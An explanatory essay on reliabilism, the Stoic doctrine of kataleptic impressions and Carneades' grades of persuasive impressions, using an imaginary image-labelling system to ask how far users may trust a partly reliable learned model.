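# Reliable belief by threshold or by degree, and how to judge partly reliable learned systems

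## Reliability, belief and learned systems

Reliabilism is a family of theories in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and belief. These theories hold that the standing of a belief depends on how reliably its source leads to the truth. A belief formed by looking carefully in good light has better standing than a guess, because careful looking is more often right. The theories took their present form in the twentieth century, but philosophers have argued since antiquity about how reliable a source has to be. The Stoics, a Greek school that began around 300 BC, held that knowledge has no degrees. Other philosophers have required only that a source be right often enough, or have held that the standing of a belief rises and falls with the reliability of its source.

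The same dispute now applies to learned systems, which are computer programs that engineers train on data, whereas older programs followed rules that someone wrote out. A learned system is often right on some kinds of input and wrong on others, so its users have to decide how much to trust its answers.

### Belief, justification and knowledge

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true. Belief in this sense is yes-or-no, so a person believes it is raining, believes it is not, or has no belief about it. People can also be more or less confident that something is true. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and write it as a number between 0 and 1. A credence of 0.9 in rain means being nearly sure of it, and a credence of 0.5 means finding rain and no rain equally likely.

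A true belief may not be knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the example of a person who guesses correctly but could just as easily have guessed the opposite, so the link between the belief and the truth is too weak for knowledge. The traditional analysis therefore also requires justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* states the analysis as follows: a person knows something if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Calling a belief "justified" expresses approval, and the main dispute is over what earns that approval. On most accounts, a belief can have either truth or justification without the other. The lucky guesser's belief is true but unjustified. A traveller who trusts a station clock that kept good time for years but stopped an hour ago has a justified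 but false belief about the time.

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that the three conditions together are not enough for knowledge. In one case of the kind he described, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith has good grounds for his belief, but it is true only by coincidence. Cases like this led philosophers to look for a tighter connection between belief and truth, and some found it in reliability.

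### Process reliabilism

The idea had forerunners. In *Knowledge*, a short note of 1929, Frank Ramsey held that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process. In 1973, David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required that laws of nature guarantee the belief's truth, which is stricter than requiring a process to be right most of the time.

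Later writers started from a version about justification, which Alvin Goldman set out in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman wanted to say when a belief is justified without using "justified", "evidence" or any other word that already contains a verdict of that kind. He concluded that theories that look only at what a person believes fail because they leave out the causes of belief. One such theory says that a belief is justified if its truth is guaranteed, as it is for any truth of mathematics. But someone might believe a very complicated mathematical truth because of a muddled argument, and nobody would call that belief justified.

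Goldman then asked which causes of belief confer justification. He observed that those that do (perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection) produce mostly true beliefs, while those that don't (wishful thinking, hunches, confused reasoning and hasty generalization) produce false beliefs much of the time. He therefore proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable belief-forming process produced it, a view philosophers now call process reliabilism. The measure of reliability here is the truth-ratio, the share of true beliefs among those a process produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the necessary truth-ratio well above one half but below one, and leaves the exact figure vague, as Goldman did.

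Goldman had to refine this because some processes work on beliefs that a person already has. Good reasoning from false premises will often reach a false conclusion. He therefore required reasoning and memory to be conditionally reliable, meaning that a sufficient share of the resulting beliefs must be true when the beliefs that went in are true. The theory then has two clauses, one for processes that work on existing beliefs and one for processes that don't.

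- If a process takes no beliefs as input, as with simple perception, and is reliable, the belief it produces is justified.
- If a process works on earlier beliefs, the new belief is justified provided that the process is conditionally reliable and the earlier beliefs are themselves justified.

A justified belief is thus one whose whole history is sound. Two consequences matter for machines as much as for people. First, a process that sometimes errs can still justify beliefs, so some justified beliefs are false. Second, a person can have a justified belief without being able to defend it, or even to tell that it is justified. Goldman's example is someone who formed a belief on good evidence but has long forgotten that evidence. The second consequence is controversial, since many philosophers think that justification means having reasons one could give. It also makes the theory attractive to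 people who write about learned systems, whose inner workings their users mostly cannot follow.

### Learned systems and the image reader

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe the standard way of building and testing a learned system. Engineers collect examples that each pair an input with the right answer, such as the text of an email with the label "spam" or "not spam". They then use a computer to search a large set of possible rules for turning inputs into labels, looking for one that fits the examples well. This search is called training, and the examples used in it are the training set. The engineers want a rule that also does well on emails nobody has labelled yet. A rule's accuracy is the probability that it gives the right label to a new case from the same source as the examples, and its error rate is the probability that it gives a wrong one.

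Success on the training set is a poor guide to accuracy, because a system can fit its examples so closely that it picks up their accidental features along with whatever pattern they share. As an extreme case, Grote and colleagues mention that a deep neural network (a learned system with a very large number of adjustable values) can fit pure random noise very well and then fail on anything new. Engineers therefore hold back some of the examples as a test set, which plays no part in choosing the rule. The share of test examples that the finished system gets right is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. If engineers look at the test results and then go back to pick a better rule, they have turned the test set into training material, and their next estimate will tend to be too high. Holding examples back also leaves fewer to learn from.

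An imaginary system, the image reader, can make the philosophical questions concrete. It takes an image and returns a label for what the image shows. Its makers test it on 1,000 images, 900 of common kinds and 100 of rare kinds.

| Images | Number | Right | Wrong | Truth-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 873 | 27 | 97% |
| Rare | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 923 | 77 | 92.3% |

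The overall error rate is 7.7%. Rare images make up a tenth of the test set but account for 50 of the 77 mistakes.

### The user's belief and the system's

Reliabilism is a theory about beliefs, so before applying it to the image reader we have to say whose belief we are assessing. When a user reads the label "heron" and comes to believe that the image shows a heron, the user's belief can be true or false, justified or not, whatever goes on inside the machine.

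Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, is concerned with the beliefs of an algorithm's users. He holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and he defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time. He adds that people must have designed, coded and maintained the algorithm with the help of what he calls reliability indicators, which include technical measures, expert skill and the standards of a scientific field. One of his cases is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers. A team led by a researcher named Richardson used it to select baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán asks whether the team, rather than BenevolentAI, was justified in believing that the drug was a medically valid choice.

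One complication in applying Goldman's theory to such cases is that he limited belief-forming processes, with some hesitation, to events inside the believer's nervous system. On that reading, the image reader is part of the user's surroundings, like the light in which one looks at a bird, and the process to assess is the user's habit of accepting labels. Durán instead requires the algorithm to be reliable. These two approaches can give different figures for reliability. A user who accepts every label on the test set ends up with 923 true beliefs out of 1,000. A more careful user, who can tell when an image is of a rare kind and ignores its label, ends up with 873 true beliefs out of 900. Both use the same algorithm, but the careful user's beliefs have a higher truth-ratio.

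Whether a learned system has beliefs of its own is a separate question. It hardly arises for the image reader, but it is disputed for language models, which can make assertions in fluent text. Most arguments about the reliability of learned systems do not depend on the answer, because they concern the user's belief.

### Four questions about reliability

The table shows how often the image reader was right on 1,000 images. This is not yet enough to judge whether it is reliable, because people use "reliable" to answer at least four different questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

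Reliability comes in degrees, but a status that depends on it, such as knowledge or justification, may not. Examination marks run from 0 to 100, for example, yet a candidate either passes or fails. On an all-or-nothing account, knowledge or justification works like a pass. A source must reach some level of reliability, called the reliability threshold, and going beyond it adds nothing to the status. On a graded account, the status works like the mark and rises with reliability. Goldman wrote as if justification were all-or-nothing, for simplicity, but said that it is not purely so. In his example, Jones believes he has just seen a mountain goat. His belief is more justified if he had a good look at it from 30 yards than if he glimpsed it from a long way off, and Goldman's explanation is that hasty, distant looks lead to error more often. Degrees of status are different from degrees of confidence.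 Someone may have a credence of only 0.6 in rain and be entirely justified in having exactly that credence.

Reliability can be measured either by what a source has actually done (or will do over the long run) or by its propensity, meaning how it would perform in situations that may never arise. Goldman left the choice open because people ordinarily expect the two to agree. Durán prefers propensity, so he treats a good record as evidence of reliability rather than as reliability itself. The image reader's record is 923 correct labels out of 1,000, and its makers have to infer its propensity from that. Tang (2025), in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, points out that a degree of belief is not in general true or false, so its reliability cannot straightforwardly be measured by the share of beliefs that are true. The table counts only right and wrong labels, so it would be the same whether the image reader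 attached low confidence to its 77 mistakes or high confidence to every label.

Measured reliability also depends on the range of evaluation, the set of cases over which one measures. The image reader's truth-ratio is 97% on common images, 50% on rare ones, and 92.3% on a test set in which one image in ten is rare, and all three figures are correct. Likewise, Jones's eyes have one truth-ratio for goats at 30 yards, a lower one for goats on a far ridge, and one in between for goats in general. Goldman saw that this was a critical problem for his theory, because only a general kind of process can be right 80% of the time, and how reliable the kind is depends partly on how broadly one defines it. He thought that people ordinarily define the kinds broadly, but he could not give a precise rule for how broadly. Which figure should decide the standing of a belief about one particular rare image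 is still contested.

Finally, how reliable a source must be before one acts on it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Grote and colleagues argue that when a system does worse in use than in training, the acceptable loss of accuracy depends on how serious errors are in that field. An error rate of 7.7% may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for choosing a patient's treatment. Grote and colleagues also distinguish a system's prediction from the decision a person bases on it, since a doctor or judge will usually have other evidence to weigh. Two doctors could therefore agree on every figure in the table and agree that a belief based on the label is justified, while one acts on it and the other orders a second test.

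## The Stoic view that knowledge has no degrees

The Stoic account of knowledge is the strictest of the all-or-nothing accounts and one of the oldest. Zeno of Citium, who founded the Stoic school in Athens, held that a person either has knowledge or lacks it, and that someone who nearly has it lacks it as completely as someone who is far from it. None of the early Stoics' treatises survives whole, so historians reconstruct the theory from later writers. The main ones are Cicero, the Roman statesman, whose *Academica* (45 BC) presents both sides; Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who wrote around AD 200; and Diogenes Laertius, a biographer of philosophers. Cicero and Sextus both sided with the Stoics' opponents, so much of the theory comes from people who were trying to refute it.

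### From impression to knowledge

Cicero reports that Zeno explained his theory with his hands. An open palm stood for an impression. He curled his fingers slightly for assent and clenched them into a fist for katalepsis, a Greek word for grasping. Then he gripped the fist tightly in his other hand to represent knowledge.

An impression is a change in the mind, usually caused by an outside object through the senses. In adults it is also a thought that they could put into words. Hensley's *Stoic Epistemology* gives the example of someone who stands in front of a tree and has the impression that it is an oak. She does not believe that it is an oak until she assents, which means accepting the impression as true, and she can withhold assent if the light is poor or she knows little about trees. Most assent is automatic, but the Stoics held that even automatic assent is in our power.

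Katalepsis is assent to a kataleptic impression, which Sextus describes as true and such that it could not be false. Schwab and Shogry, in *Epicureans and Stoics on the Rationality of Perception*, describe katalepsis as, roughly, a belief whose origin guarantees its truth. The impression alone is not katalepsis, because a person can have it and still not assent to it.

For knowledge, the grasp must also be so firm that no argument can loosen it. Hensley explains that there must be no argument that ought to change the person's mind, so mere stubbornness is not enough. Frede (1987), in *Stoics and Skeptics on Clear and Distinct Impressions*, shows why this requirement applies to all of a person's beliefs. A skilled opponent can start from a single false belief and lead its holder, by valid steps, to give up something she had grasped. While she has even one false belief, her hold on the rest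 is not secure, so she cannot acquire Stoic knowledge one fact at a time.

### Opinion, the sage and the drowning man

The Stoics called assent to anything non-kataleptic opinion. Sextus's text defines opinion as "weak and false" assent, but Hankinson, in *Stoic Epistemology*, thinks a copyist almost certainly added the words "and false" by mistake. Hensley leaves it open whether the Stoics recognised true opinions. If Hankinson is right, a lucky guess and an error are both opinions, since in both cases the person accepted something without a guarantee that it was true.

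The sage, the Stoics' ideal wise person, has no opinions, but she is not omniscient. On Frede's account, the Stoics thought that only a superhuman mind could sort every true impression from every false one. Nature gave human beings the lesser ability to pick out the kataleptic impressions, and the sage avoids error by withholding assent from all the others, including many that are true.

This would leave her little to go on in daily life, and an anecdote suggests how the Stoics coped. King Ptolemy served the Stoic Sphaerus wax birds. When Sphaerus reached for them, the king accused him of assenting to something false. Sphaerus answered that he had assented only to its being reasonable to think they were birds. Hankinson accepts, with some reservations, that the story illustrates a real Stoic move, and adds that one could easily say it makes infallibility too easy to achieve. Sphaerus reached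 for the birds because he believed they were real, and that belief was false even though the one he admitted to was safe.

The Stoics held that knowledge, like virtue, has no degrees, and that everyone who is not a sage is a fool. Plutarch, a later critic of the school, reports their comparison with a drowning man. Someone an arm's length below the surface is drowning just as much as someone five hundred fathoms down, and people who are close to virtue are likewise still in a state of vice.

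Sextus also reports that katalepsis is common to sages and fools. An ordinary person who looks at a tree in good light has a kataleptic impression that it is a tree, and normally assents to it. According to Frede, the result is both katalepsis and opinion, because the impression is of the right kind but the assent is not firm. Whether fools therefore know anything depends partly on translation. Shogry's *Creating a Mind Fit for Truth* uses "knowledge" for katalepsis and "understanding" for what only the sage has, so in its vocabulary fools know a great deal. Everyone can achieve katalepsis, but perhaps nobody can achieve the sage's understanding. Neither comes in degrees, because an impression is either kataleptic or not, and a person's assent either withstands all argument or does not.

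This also explains how a person can make progress without gaining any of the sage's knowledge. In what Hensley calls a speculative account, a student learns to check the light, the distance, the condition of her eyes and mind, and how much she knows about the subject, and she assents less and less often to impressions that fail these checks. She gets closer to the sage's knowledge, but she has none of it until she stops assenting to such impressions altogether. The Stoics did not claim to have reached that point themselves. Frede concludes that, by their own standard, they had no knowledge, and that they maintained only that human beings could attain it.

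### What makes an impression kataleptic

Everything in the theory rests on there being impressions that could not be false. In the standard definition, which Sextus reports, an impression is kataleptic if it meets three conditions:

1. It comes from what is.
2. What is has stamped and moulded it, exactly as it is.
3. It is of a kind that could not come from what is not.

Scholars disagree about what the phrase "what is" means, and its meaning affects what each clause excludes. Suppose it means an existing object. Then the requirement that an impression come from what is excludes figments, such as a madman's visions of things that are not there. The requirement of exact stamping excludes cases like that of Orestes, who in his madness took his sister Electra for a Fury. Electra was there, but the impression did not represent her as she was.

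Hensley points out that, on this reading, every impression would satisfy the first clause. In Stoic physics only existing things can cause anything, so even an impression of a ghost has real causes, such as wind, a shadow and a frightened mind. Frede and Shogry take "what is" to mean what is the case, so that the clause excludes every false impression. On Shogry's version, the stamping clause then rules out impressions that are true by luck. He imagines a student who reads the Saturday timetable on a Friday and concludes that he will catch his train if he reaches the station at 12:10. The Friday train should have left at 11:45, but it is running half an hour late, so he does catch it. His belief is true only because the delay happened to make up for his mistake, much like Smith's belief in Gettier's case of the Ford.

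The last clause excludes even a true and exact impression if a false one could be just like it. Cicero says that Zeno added this clause after questioning by Arcesilaus, head of the rival Academy. In the exchange as Cicero imagines it, Arcesilaus asked whether the definition would still hold if a true impression had exactly the same form as a false one, and Zeno saw that nobody could then grasp anything through either. On Frede's reading, the Stoics thought that any impression that met the first two conditions would also meet this one, and they spelled it out only because the Academics denied this. In Sextus's comparison, kataleptic impressions differ from all others in the way horned snakes differ from other snakes.

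### The Academic objection

The Academy was Plato's old school, and Arcesilaus had turned it towards scepticism. He would argue against whatever anyone else asserted. Frede stresses that such arguments borrowed the opponent's premises, so an Academic who argued that nothing can be known did not have to believe it. Cicero sets out the argument against the Stoics in four premises:

1. Some impressions are false.
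2. Nobody can grasp anything through a false impression.
3. If two impressions do not differ, it cannot be that one of them allows a grasp and the other does not.
4. For every true impression from the senses, there is another that does not differ from it and does not allow a grasp.

It follows that nobody can grasp anything through the senses. The Academics then argued from the Stoics' own ideal that if the sage never opines and there is nothing for her to grasp, she should never assent to anything.

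Epicurus, who founded another school of the time, rejected the argument by denying that any sense impression is false. The Stoics accepted that some are. Everyone agreed that false impressions give no grasp, and that if two impressions do not differ, either both give a grasp or neither does. The whole dispute was therefore about whether, for every true impression, there could be a false one that does not differ from it.

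The Academics used examples to argue that counterparts exist. Suppose I see Castor and assent to the impression that it is Castor. He has an identical twin, Pollux, and I can't tell from my impression which of them I am seeing. Hankinson remarks that I am most likely to assent rashly when I don't know there is a twin. The Academics made the same argument with eggs. If someone swaps one egg for another without my seeing, I will say that it is the same egg. Cicero also asks whether anyone could tell apart a hundred imprints of one ring in the same wax.

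Other examples came from dreams, drink and madness. Heracles, in a fit of madness, mistook his own children for those of his enemy Eurystheus and killed them. His false impression of the children moved him to act with as much force as his true impression of his arrows. So if force and vividness were the mark of a kataleptic impression, a false impression had that mark too.

The counterpart premise has two versions. In the stronger, the true and the false impression are exactly alike. In the weaker, they differ too little for the person who has them to tell them apart. The weaker version is much easier to defend, and it is enough for the Academics if assent has to rest on what the person can tell. But they need it to hold for every true impression, and Hankinson doubts that this is plausible for someone wide awake in broad daylight, looking at his own computer. The argument requires that anyone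 could be deceived about anything, and strange cases show only that people are sometimes deceived.

### The Stoic replies

The Stoics first answered that no two things are exactly alike, a principle they based on their physics and did not invent for this debate. Castor and Pollux must therefore differ somewhere, so an impression that captures Castor's features exactly could not have come from Pollux. Cicero grants the principle but falls back on the weaker version of the premise, that the twins still seem alike, which is enough to deceive the observer.

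So the Stoics needed to show that people can detect these differences, and they appealed to training. Lucullus, who speaks for the Stoic side in the *Academica*, mentions poultry farmers on Delos who could look at an egg and usually tell which hen had laid it, and musicians who recognise a piece from the first notes of the flute. Shogry explains that, in Stoic psychology, the mind uses its stock of concepts to form an impression, so an expert and a beginner form different impressions from the same sensory input. The farmer's impressions of two eggs differ, while a beginner's are alike, so neither of the beginner's impressions gives him a grasp of which egg he is looking at. He can still grasp that it is an egg, just as someone who has never heard of peacocks can grasp that there is a colourful bird in front of him.

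This reply sets a standard that few people could meet even for their own neighbours. Frede says that nobody can have a kataleptic impression that this is Socrates without being able to distinguish Socrates from all other objects. The reply also requires the sage to know the limits of her expertise. Sextus describes a snake that puts its head out of a hole full of snakes, and then a head appears again. Unless the sage is an expert on snakes, she cannot tell whether it is the same snake, and she cannot discover this limit from how the second head looks. Shogry answers that she withholds assent because she knows she has never learned to tell snakes apart.

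Madness is harder to answer because it may also damage the judgment needed to detect it. Lucullus claims that people feel a fit of madness coming on and notice when it lifts. Shogry builds on this by arguing that a sage who remembers the room spinning a moment ago has a reason to distrust the perfectly clear pink elephant she sees now. Cicero thought it absurd to expect such recollection from someone in the middle of a fit, and pointed to Heracles. It is not obvious that a disturbance of the mind always gives noticeable signs or that it soon passes, and Shogry concedes that the reply needs both assumptions.

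Hankinson makes a logical point that helps the Stoics more. A dreamer can wrongly think he is awake, but it does not follow that someone awake can wrongly think he is dreaming. Similarly, people who lack a kataleptic impression may believe they have one, but this does not show that people who do have one cannot recognise it. The Stoics needed only some cases in which people have such impressions and recognise them. They still had to explain how this recognition works, and Hankinson judges that neither side could settle the matter by trading examples.

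Later Stoics added that a kataleptic impression is the criterion of truth only when there is no obstacle to it. Their reason was a case from myth, in which Heracles brings Alcestis back from the dead to her husband Admetus. Admetus sees her clearly, and his impression meets every condition in the definition, but he does not believe it, because he reasons that the dead do not return and that spirits sometimes wander about. When there is no such obstacle, Sextus reports, the impression takes hold of us practically by the hair and drags us to assent.

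The added clause deals with a good impression that someone rejects, but not with a bad impression that someone accepts, which was the case the Academics were pressing. It also makes a person's use of a kataleptic impression depend on her other beliefs, which may be false. Menelaus, for example, had been travelling with a phantom that he took for his wife Helen. When he met the real Helen, he refused to believe it was her because he was sure he had left her on his ship. Sextus made the broader complaint that the Stoic account was circular. The Stoics explained a kataleptic impression as one that comes from a real object, and a real object as one that gives rise to a kataleptic impression, so neither notion helps anyone identify the other.

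### Whether the perceiver can detect the mark

These exchanges depend on what distinguishes a kataleptic impression from others, and on whether the person who has it can tell. On one family of readings, a kataleptic impression is clearer and more detailed than any other, and a careful person can see that it is. The case of Heracles is again a difficulty, because it seems a hallucination can be just as clear. A defender of these readings has to say that every false impression has some flaw, however hard to find.

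Frede proposed a causal reading instead. An impression is kataleptic because it arose in the normal way, with nothing wrong in the eye, the object, its position, the manner of seeing or the mind. Such an impression must be true. Its history also leaves a mark on it, and the mind responds to that mark by assenting. The perceiver need not notice the mark, much as a person can treat two kinds of people differently without realising it. Frede argues that requiring perceivers to notice it would lead to a regress. If they first had to judge that an impression has the mark, something would have to guarantee that judgment too. He adds that, on the Stoic view, people form everyday concepts such as "tree" and "human being" from kataleptic impressions without being aware that they are sorting impressions.

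Hankinson objects that Frede's view would make much of the Academics' criticism irrelevant. They kept asking how anyone could tell which impressions were kataleptic, and a Stoic who held Frede's view could have replied that nobody needs to. Lucullus instead insists that we must know things and know that we know them. Shogry points out that Menelaus is also a problem for Frede, since he had a kataleptic impression that Helen was in front of him but did not assent to it. Shogry keeps the causal definition but gives awareness a larger role. On his view, every kataleptic impression is clear, but some clear impressions are not kataleptic, and the sage tells them apart by monitoring the circumstances. This fits the cases of the snakes and Menelaus better than Frede's version, though its account of madness still depends on the two doubtful assumptions.

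The causal reading brings the Stoics close to process reliabilism with the reliability threshold set at 100%. On both views a belief owes its standing to how it came about, and the believer may be unable to defend it. But a process could have a perfect truth-ratio by luck, whereas the Stoics required that the impression could not have come from what is not. Their requirement is closer to Armstrong's demand that laws of nature guarantee the belief's truth, and stricter than the modern safety condition, which requires only that the belief could not easily have been false. If "normal conditions" are defined as those in which people do not go wrong, then perception under normal conditions is infallible by definition and the guarantee is trivial. Frede avoids this only if one can say what counts as normal without mentioning truth, and the five conditions on eye, object, position, manner and mind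 are a start. The comparison with reliabilism fits only katalepsis, because the sage's knowledge also requires assent that no argument can shake, which a reliable origin does not supply.

In the 80s BC Philo of Larissa, then head of the Academy, took a step towards ordinary reliabilism. He gave up the Stoic requirement that a false impression could not be just like the true one, but still held that people know things. As Hankinson reconstructs his view, a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and she stands in the right relation to it, although she can never be certain that she does. Philo's pupil Antiochus was scandalised, because he held that there was no knowledge without the Stoic guarantee.

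### Chrysippus and the heap

The Academics could also produce near-identical impressions without appealing to twins or madmen, by using the sorites, or heap argument. It asks whether three things are few, then whether four are, and so on, adding one each time. Nobody can say which number is the last that counts as few. Yet somewhere in the series, a true impression that so many are few lies next to a false one that hardly differs from it. Cicero says that the same questioning works for rich and poor, famous and obscure, large and small. The Stoics could not dismiss such cases as marginal because, as Shogry notes, they discussed impressions like "ten is few" as kataleptic.

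Chrysippus, the third head of the Stoic school, advised people to stop answering some time before they reached the unclear cases. The later Academic Carneades replied that he didn't mind if Chrysippus snored as well, since someone would soon wake him and ask about the next number. In Cicero's account, the Stoic then compares himself to a driver who pulls up his horses before the edge. Cicero objects that if the cases are still clear when the Stoic falls silent, he is refusing assent to something clear, and if they are not, he has admitted that there are things here he does not grasp.

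Cicero's first alternative is less damaging than he makes it sound. The sage must never accept what is not kataleptic, and staying silent about a clear truth does not break that rule. By stopping early she gives up some answers she could have had, but she never gives a wrong one. The more serious problem is that she has to know when to stop. "Clear" is vague in the same way as "few", so a questioner can ask at each step whether the case is still clear, and the point where the clear cases end is no easier to locate than the boundary between few and many.

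### The image reader by the Stoic standard

Suppose that the image reader returns "heron" with the same stated confidence for a photograph of a heron and a photograph of an egret. By the Stoic standard the user grasps nothing in either case, because the signal that came with the right answer could also have come with a wrong one. The truth-ratio of 97% on common images makes no difference. If the 27 wrong labels carried the same signals as the 873 right ones, none of the 873 qualifies, and reducing the 27 mistakes to one would not help if that one could still carry the same signal as any of the right labels. A sage would either decline all 1,000 labels, and so forgo 923 right answers, or, like Sphaerus, assent only to the claim that it is reasonable that the bird is a heron. On Frede's reading the user would not have to notice the difference between good and bad labels, but a difference would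 have to exist and control which labels she accepted. A signal that never accompanied a mistake on the test images would still not be enough, since the Stoics required that it never could accompany one.

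## Carneades and degrees of persuasiveness

The Academics concluded that a wise person should never assent to anything, and the Stoics replied that nobody could live like that. In Stoic theory, a person acts only after accepting some impression as true, so someone who suspended judgment about everything would not even reach for food. Historians call this the apraxia, or inaction, objection.

Obdrzalek (2006), in *Living in Doubt*, follows the historian Gisela Striker in distinguishing two versions of the objection. In one, a person who never assents cannot act at all. In the other, she has no basis for her decisions, so she could not lead an orderly life even if she could move about. The objection also concerned ordinary people, not only sages. Allen (1994), in *Academic Probabilism and Stoic Epistemology*, explains that the Stoics knew ordinary people often assent to impressions that are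 not kataleptic, but thought they survive this only because the great majority of the impressions they accept are kataleptic.

Arcesilaus replied to both versions. Plutarch reports an argument, which historians attribute to Arcesilaus, that an impression can move a person to act without any separate act of assent. This explains how she moves, but it makes her action no different from an animal's, and the Stoics thought assent set human action apart. Arcesilaus also replied that someone who suspends judgment can make decisions by following what is reasonable, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism* lists as his practical criterion.

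The Stoics themselves used the word "reasonable". Zeno defined a reasonable proposition as one more disposed to be true than false, such as "I shall be alive tomorrow", and Sphaerus used the same idea to defend himself when the king caught him reaching for wax birds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004) suggests that Arcesilaus borrowed so heavily from the Stoics to show them that they could already explain how a sceptic acts. His answer therefore had little appeal for anyone who was not a Stoic.

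### The three grades

Carneades (214–129 BC), who led the Academy about a century after Arcesilaus, gave a fuller answer. He proposed that people can live by impressions that are *pithanon*, a Greek word meaning persuasive. Sextus sets out the theory in the first book of *Against the Logicians*. An impression is true or false depending on its object, and it also seems true or false to the person who has it. Persuasive impressions are those that seem true. Some of them are dim, because the object is small or far away or the person's sight is weak, and these rarely convince anyone. Carneades relied on the vivid ones. He accepted that a vivid impression can be false, but said we should still generally trust such impressions because they are mostly true.

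Sextus then distinguishes three grades:

1. A persuasive impression seems true, and vividly so.
2. An undiverted impression is persuasive, and none of the impressions that accompany it draws the person away from accepting it.
3. A tested impression is persuasive and undiverted, and the person has also examined the accompanying impressions one by one and the conditions in which they arose.

The undiverted grade depends on the idea that impressions hang together like the links of a chain. A doctor, for example, diagnoses fever from the pulse and flushed face as well as hot skin. Sextus compares the tested grade to the way citizens question each candidate for public office before trusting him with it. Someone testing an impression checks that her eyes are sound, that the object is not too small or too far away, that the air is clear, and that she is awake and in her right mind. In Allen's example,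 someone who glimpses, from far down the platform, a friend boarding a train has reason to distrust the impression, even if nothing else she saw conflicts with it.

Sextus's main illustration is a man who mistakes a coil of rope for a snake in a dark room. He jumps over it, then turns back and sees that it has not moved, which inclines him to think it is not a snake. But snakes also lie still when they are numb with cold, so he prods it with a stick. It still does not move, and he accepts that it is not a snake. His first impression was persuasive but false, and he corrected it by gathering further impressions that a snake would have been unlikely to give him.

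### Menelaus and Helen

Sextus illustrates the undiverted impression by contrast, returning to the case of Menelaus. Menelaus met the real Helen while he believed she was on his ship, where there was only the phantom. He saw his wife in ideal conditions, and his impression was vivid and true, but his belief about the ship diverted him from accepting it.

This is a strange way to recommend checking impressions, because the check leads Menelaus away from the truth. Allen suggests that Carneades first devised the case as a counterexample to the Stoics, who held that a kataleptic impression needs no support from other impressions. Menelaus had such an impression by their standards, and he rejected it for a respectable reason. If he was right to do so, the weight of any impression depends on what else a person has seen and believes. Someone who became better at weighing evidence would then sometimes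 reject a perfectly clear truth without fault, so she would not be progressing towards the Stoic sage.

Allen also suggests that the Stoics could reply that Menelaus did assent to the impression of Helen but withdrew his assent at once because of plausible but mistaken reasoning. The Stoics described weakness of will in a similar way, as a rapid wavering between two judgments. On this account, the impression produced assent as it should, and the fault lay in his reasoning. Allen concedes that this defence may stretch the Stoic notion of assent too far, since it means that Menelaus accepted that this was Helen while refusing to believe his eyes.

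Sextus orders the grades differently in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, where he puts the tested impression before the undiverted one. Cicero speaks only of persuasive impressions that nothing impedes. Allen doubts that Carneades had three fixed grades. Suppose an impression agrees with all its companions, and the person then discovers that the light was bad. If "undiverted" were a grade that an impression reached and kept, this one would still be undiverted even though she no longer accepts it. Allen takes the word to mean only that the checks she has made so far have turned up nothing against the impression. She can make them in any order, and it may be sensible to ask whether she is drowsy before she checks anything else. There is also no final check, so she may always have stopped too soon.

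### How much checking is enough

Carneades made the amount of checking depend on how important the matter is and how much time there is. Sextus compares this with how people question witnesses. In a minor matter we question one witness, and in a more important one, several. When even more depends on the answer, we check each witness's testimony against the others'. Carneades' followers likewise used the merely persuasive impression in trivial matters, the undiverted impression in more important ones, and the tested impression in matters that bear on happiness.

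Lack of time can override importance. A soldier fleeing his enemies has the impression that more of them are lying in ambush in a ditch, and he swerves away at once. His life is at stake, but he cannot stop to investigate. Sextus mentions only the shortage of time, but the consequences of the two possible mistakes also matter. Avoiding an empty ditch means only a short detour, while ignoring a real ambush may get the soldier killed. The man who jumps over the rope is in the same position. Both can act sensibly without thinking the danger more likely than not, so a weak impression is enough for avoiding a danger, though it would not be enough for walking into the ditch.

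### What the grades measure

The grades are most plainly degrees of confidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory, the more checks an impression survives, the more confidence a person will have in it. The scale is finer than three steps, because Sextus adds that one impression can be more undiverted than another. Permission to act works differently. On any given occasion the person either has checked enough or has not, and the amount that counts as enough varies with time and importance. The same impression with the same support might therefore do for choosing a path through a wood but not for a decision about how to live. (Philosophers today still argue about how far the stakes should affect what we accept.)

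It is harder to say whether the grades are also degrees of reliability. Carneades said that persuasive impressions are true for the most part, but he meant persuasive impressions in general and gave no separate truth-ratio for each grade. Whether he thought that tested impressions are true more often depends on what he meant by "persuasive", which scholars have interpreted in two ways.

On the weaker reading, a persuasive impression is one that convinces the person and moves her to act. Obdrzalek discusses Michael Frede's version, which distinguishes having a view from making a claim. Someone who makes a claim holds that it is true and that there are reasons for it, while someone who only has a view is left with an impression and goes along with it. People look more closely before some actions, but on this reading that is just a fact about human psychology, and they need not think that looking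 closely brings them nearer the truth.

Obdrzalek objects that this reading makes the checks pointless. If they have nothing to do with truth, she argues, a person has no more reason to test the air than to dance a jig. She also thinks the reading fails to answer the Stoics, who wanted a standard for deciding what to do, because an impression that merely causes action could guide an animal just as well. On her own, stronger reading, Carneades' follower takes a persuasive impression to be probably true but allows that it may be false. This fits the list of checks much better and makes Carneades a forerunner of the reliabilists. She acknowledges, however, that it risks committing him to the unsceptical view that people sometimes have infallible access to the truth. He did not propose degrees of knowledge on either reading, since even a tested impression could turn out to be false and so fell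 short of what the Stoics called knowledge.

### Whether the wise person may hold opinions

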